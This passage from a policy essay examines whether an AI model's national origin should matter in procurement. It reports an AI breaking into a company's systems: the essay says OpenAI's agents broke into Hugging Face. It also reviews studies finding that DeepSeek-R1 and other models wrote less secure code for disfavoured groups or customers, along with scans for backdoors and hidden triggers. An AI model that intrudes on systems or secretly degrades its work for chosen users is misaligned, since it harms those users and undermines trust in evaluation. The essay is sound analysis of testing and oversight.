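In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community. Every attempt had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. In one version, anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts because R1 had not written a working login check. When asked for a football fan club's website, R1 also made mistakes, but less serious ones.

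The rise in the Tibet case is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate. CrowdStrike's design implies about 250 answers per description. If the answers were independent, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, and three or four of the other 120 descriptions would differ from the baseline by at least that much by chance. So the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike's broader result is more persuasive, because mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code, and a pattern matching the topics that Beijing considers sensitive is unlikely to arise by chance.

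CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the party line may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it writes. Unusual descriptions might also distract a model. CrowdStrike's list included the Islamic State, which Beijing and Washington both condemn, so comparing that result with the one for Uyghurs would help distinguish the two explanations.

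In *DeepSh*t*, HiddenLayer's Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) found nothing overtly malicious in the code that DeepSeek published with R1's weights. They warned that this could change at any moment and might not hold for versions adapted by others. Loading R1 also required users to let the repository's code run on their machines. The researchers advised against using the model in production, even on a company's own hardware, until others had tested it more. Protect AI also scanned the published files and found no back doors.

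Gradient Flow says HiddenLayer found no evidence of "country-specific backdoors", which is a broader claim than HiddenLayer made in its January report on the code around the weights. HiddenLayer's later study, *DeepSeek-R1 Architecture* (Evans, 2025), describes a test that recognises R1 by its structure. The test identified R1 and its close relative V3, with no false alarms among nearly 50,000 other public models. A company can use it to discover that staff have installed R1 without permission, but it provides no evidence about hidden triggers. HiddenLayer's work makes crude malware in the official release unlikely. It doesn't conflict with CrowdStrike's results, because a model can write worse code for some customers without anyone having planted a backdoor.

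The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a related experiment in May 2026. According to Help Net Security, it ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, and varied whom the user appeared to work for. Three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder did worst, with about 130% more vulnerabilities than for a neutral user, while Claude's code became more secure. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the fewest vulnerabilities overall, so a buyer who excluded Chinese models would have rejected the best-scoring model.

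Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and acknowledges that its results don't show deliberate insertion. Both experiments also suggest that knowing a model's origin can help evaluators design tests without requiring different criteria. Researchers thought of varying the customer because they knew where the models came from, but evaluators can run the same kind of test on every model, using Chinese and Russian customers for American models and American customers for Chinese models.

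### The case for counting origin

The opposing case also has three premises: a government can order a company to do something later, no test of the current product measures that risk, and a developer's country is a reasonable guide to which government might give the order.

Much of the evidence for the first comes from Chinese law. Besides cooperating with intelligence work, companies must report software flaws to the authorities before repairing them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). This early notice could let the government exploit a flaw before customers can install a fix. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, adds that Chinese law often forbids companies to reveal that they have received a security request.

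One commenter on the bureau's draft called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian firms have good reason to avoid starting a conflict. The bureau conceded that many of the risks were "forward-looking", but thought the strategic benefit might outweigh the consequences for Beijing or Moscow. That is plausible in a war but much less so in peacetime, when a single discovered abuse could drive away most of a Chinese developer's foreign customers.

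The second premise is true, because an inspector can't observe an order that no official has given. But an inspector can find out whether the company would be able to carry out such an order. If a ministry runs the model on a machine with no outside connection and decides when to install new versions, the developer has no prompts to hand over and can't alter the installed copy. Testing who can read the data and who can change the system therefore covers part of the danger, and evaluators can do it the same way for every supplier.

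As for the third premise, a developer's nationality is often a poor guide to who can interfere with its product. Russian intelligence reached nine American agencies through SolarWinds, an American supplier. The bureau cites that attack to show what Russia can do, but a ban on Russian suppliers would not have stopped it. Cursor's Composer 2 had an American seller and a Chinese base model. A rule based on the seller's location would have missed the Chinese model, while one based on the base model's origin might have treated a copy on an American server as if it were hosted in China.

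### Two products that differ only in their government

In a hypothetical case, two companies offer a ministry the same letter-writing assistant, with identical weights, code and servers. The servers are in one building in the ministry's capital. One company, Home, answers to the ministry's own government, and the other, Away, answers to a rival government. The table shows where the two could differ.

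| | Downloaded weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependencies** | Same components; Away's government might learn of a flaw in them first | Same components today; Away's government could order a substitution |
| **Data flows** | No difference, since the ministry holds the data | Same route and recipients; Away's government could demand the copies |
| **Telemetry** | No difference, since the ministry can block it | Same reports; Away's government could demand them |
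| **Updates** | No difference in the installed version; the next one could be harmful or never arrive | Away's government could order a change for this ministry alone, or a shutdown |

When a model's weights are downloaded, its origin can affect almost nothing in the present product. Home's and Away's files are identical, so a back door in one is also in the other. The companies could differ only in what they know. Away's engineers might know a secret phrase that triggers the back door, and they could tell their government.

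The hosted services differ from the first day, but only in legal exposure. All data would follow the same route, and both companies would report the same content, recipient, place, purpose and retention. Updates would also be identical on that day, but Away might have to obey an order that Home could ignore. Putting the servers in the ministry's own capital doesn't remove this difference if Away's engineers can reach them from abroad.

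Ministries never receive a guarantee that a foreign model is identical to a trusted domestic one, so they may treat its origin as a clue to what testing has missed. The experiment leaves out this use of origin, which *p* represents in the earlier formula.

A regime could still word its criteria identically for both companies. Each would have to name every government that can compel the company, its hosting provider or its staff to hand over data, change the product or stop the service. Home would have to name its own government, which might not concern the ministry but would probably concern Home's foreign customers.

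### Kaspersky's updates

The first of Remler's precedents concerned Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Justice Department referred the case to the Commerce Department in August 2021, and the ban came in June 2024. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the risk depended on whether Russia could use the software to harm the United States, not on how well the software caught viruses.

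Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security service when asked, and the company did not dispute this. Antivirus software also has unusually deep access to a computer, since it runs in the core of the operating system, where it can inspect any file. It needs constant updates as well, because new viruses appear every day. The bureau saw three ways to exploit these updates and the access that came with them:

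1. Kaspersky could use an update to install malicious software.
2. It could delay or withhold the descriptions of new viruses from chosen customers and leave them open to attack.
3. It could leave its own software clean and tell Russian hackers which computers ran programs with flaws they could exploit.

An inspector who checked each update might catch the first. The second would be much harder to prove, since a late update contains nothing suspicious. The third needs no change to the product. The bureau also worried about Kaspersky's telemetry. The software sent suspicious files for analysis based on indicators that the company could change daily, and Kaspersky could have chosen indicators that picked out sensitive documents instead of viruses.

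Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing and to add technical safeguards. The bureau replied that employees in Russia would still have access, and that the company's leaders could change its internal data policies at will. The published decision describes what Russia could do through Kaspersky, but cites no case in which this happened. The bureau's detailed response to the company's arguments is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge how carefully it considered them.

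Kaspersky could keep updating existing customers' software until September 29, 2024. Customers had about three months' notice, but anyone who kept using the software after that date had no protection against new viruses, as the bureau had warned.

The ban still allowed Kaspersky to offer training and purely informational services in the United States, although the same Russian laws applied to them. The bureau evidently considered jurisdiction dangerous when combined with access to customers' computers. By that reasoning, a Chinese coding agent that reads whole projects and updates itself would pose much the same risk as Kaspersky's antivirus program, but a frozen file of weights on an isolated computer would not.

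### The connected-vehicles rule

The second precedent, the January 2025 rule, covers a whole category of technology. It applies to passenger cars' communication systems, such as mobile and Wi-Fi connections, and to self-driving software. The Bureau of Industry and Security feared that China or Russia could use these systems to collect data or disable cars remotely. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Final Rule Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Connected Vehicles* (2025).

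One part of the rule closely resembles the case of Home and Away. A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars with these systems in the United States, even if every regulated component comes from somewhere else. The bureau argued that a carmaker has privileged access to all of a car's systems, and that outsiders have little oversight of what it does with them before the sale. The rule could therefore treat two identical cars differently because of who assembled them.

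The bureau declined to accept compliance with an industry cybersecurity standard as sufficient. But it said it would consider compliance when a company applied for permission to make an otherwise prohibited sale, and that outside audits and controls on how the company is run might help. Origin therefore determines whether a sale is prohibited by default, but a company can use technical evidence to get an exception. This gives it more reason to cooperate with inspectors than the Kaspersky ban did.

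One of the rule's two exemptions relevant to AI covers software written before March 17, 2026, provided that no company under a foreign adversary's control maintains or alters it afterwards. The bureau wanted to spare carmakers from having to trace who wrote old code, but the condition also puts the emphasis on who controls the code after that date. A government could treat a fixed version of Qwen the same way, as long as Alibaba had no part in maintaining it.

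The other exemption, for open-source software, fits model weights less well. It requires that anyone can obtain the complete human-readable source code, and the bureau added the words "in its entirety" because AI developers use the term "open-source" more loosely. The bureau relies on public scrutiny of such software, regardless of where its contributors live. DeepSeek's weights can be downloaded but not read as source code. The bureau made the same point about self-driving systems, whose decisions nobody can trace to particular lines of code.

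### Foreign to whom?

When the bureau issued the vehicles rule, the US list of foreign adversaries consisted of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. A German ministry can't simply borrow this list, because US companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are also foreign to Germany.

In June 2026, US export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the market for 19 days. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* describes the measure as a suspension of access for non-American users. An ally had withheld a service from European customers, a risk described in the Kaspersky decision. Washington had used its legal powers on an AI developer, after American critics of DeepSeek had cited Beijing's legal powers as a concern. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department showed that a government can also distrust a domestic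 supplier.

On July 7 the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to Lingua Sinica, its nine measures cover model evaluation, access to leading systems and the handling of software flaws. They include contingency plans in case a provider or a foreign government cuts off access to a model. Testing a model's current answers would not reveal that risk, whether the service is American or Chinese.

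Jürgen Seitz, a professor at Offenburg University in Germany, concluded from the withdrawal that Europe should use Chinese open-weight models while it develops its own. He wants the models run on European servers because he considers servers in China "uncontrollable". Home and Away makes a similar distinction between downloaded weights and hosting. China News Service, China's official news agency for overseas readers, promoted his article as evidence of "another development path" for Europe. It also cited a more cautious report by a network of European think tanks, which expected distrust of Chinese technology to continue.

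Hugging Face, an American company, has already made a similar choice. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the company instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and sent no sensitive data elsewhere. The foreign model was therefore the better option for data flows.

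Seitz's plan would still leave Europe dependent on China for new versions. Uren reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of open-weight models. If it did, European users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but they would have to make later improvements themselves.

Third countries also have their own concerns about political content. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security, so a test that covered only Taiwan and Tiananmen Square would have missed the distortions that mattered most to Estonia. Local retraining can also add bias, which evaluators would miss if they exempted domestic versions. Lingua Sinica describes a version of DeepSeek retrained in India that refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi or to accept criticism of his government.

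For China, American products are the foreign ones. Its vulnerability database also reported undisclosed telemetry in Claude Code, which sent location data to a company subject to US government authority. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that Washington could exclude Chinese models without announcing a ban. Procurement limits, export blacklists, legal liability and security warnings could together make them too risky for American companies. She doesn't expect such pressure to strengthen Chinese AI automatically, and thinks it could entrench the technology gap if Chinese firms respond only with duplicated work or poor substitutes.

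Cai nevertheless proposes that the two countries look for common evaluation methods. They could jointly develop ways to check models for software vulnerabilities and malicious code, and to test whether agents depart from the goals people set them. Her condition is that neither side has to reveal commercial secrets or core technology. Inspectors could meet this condition when examining published weights and installed programs, but probably not when they need server logs to find out who has read users' prompts.
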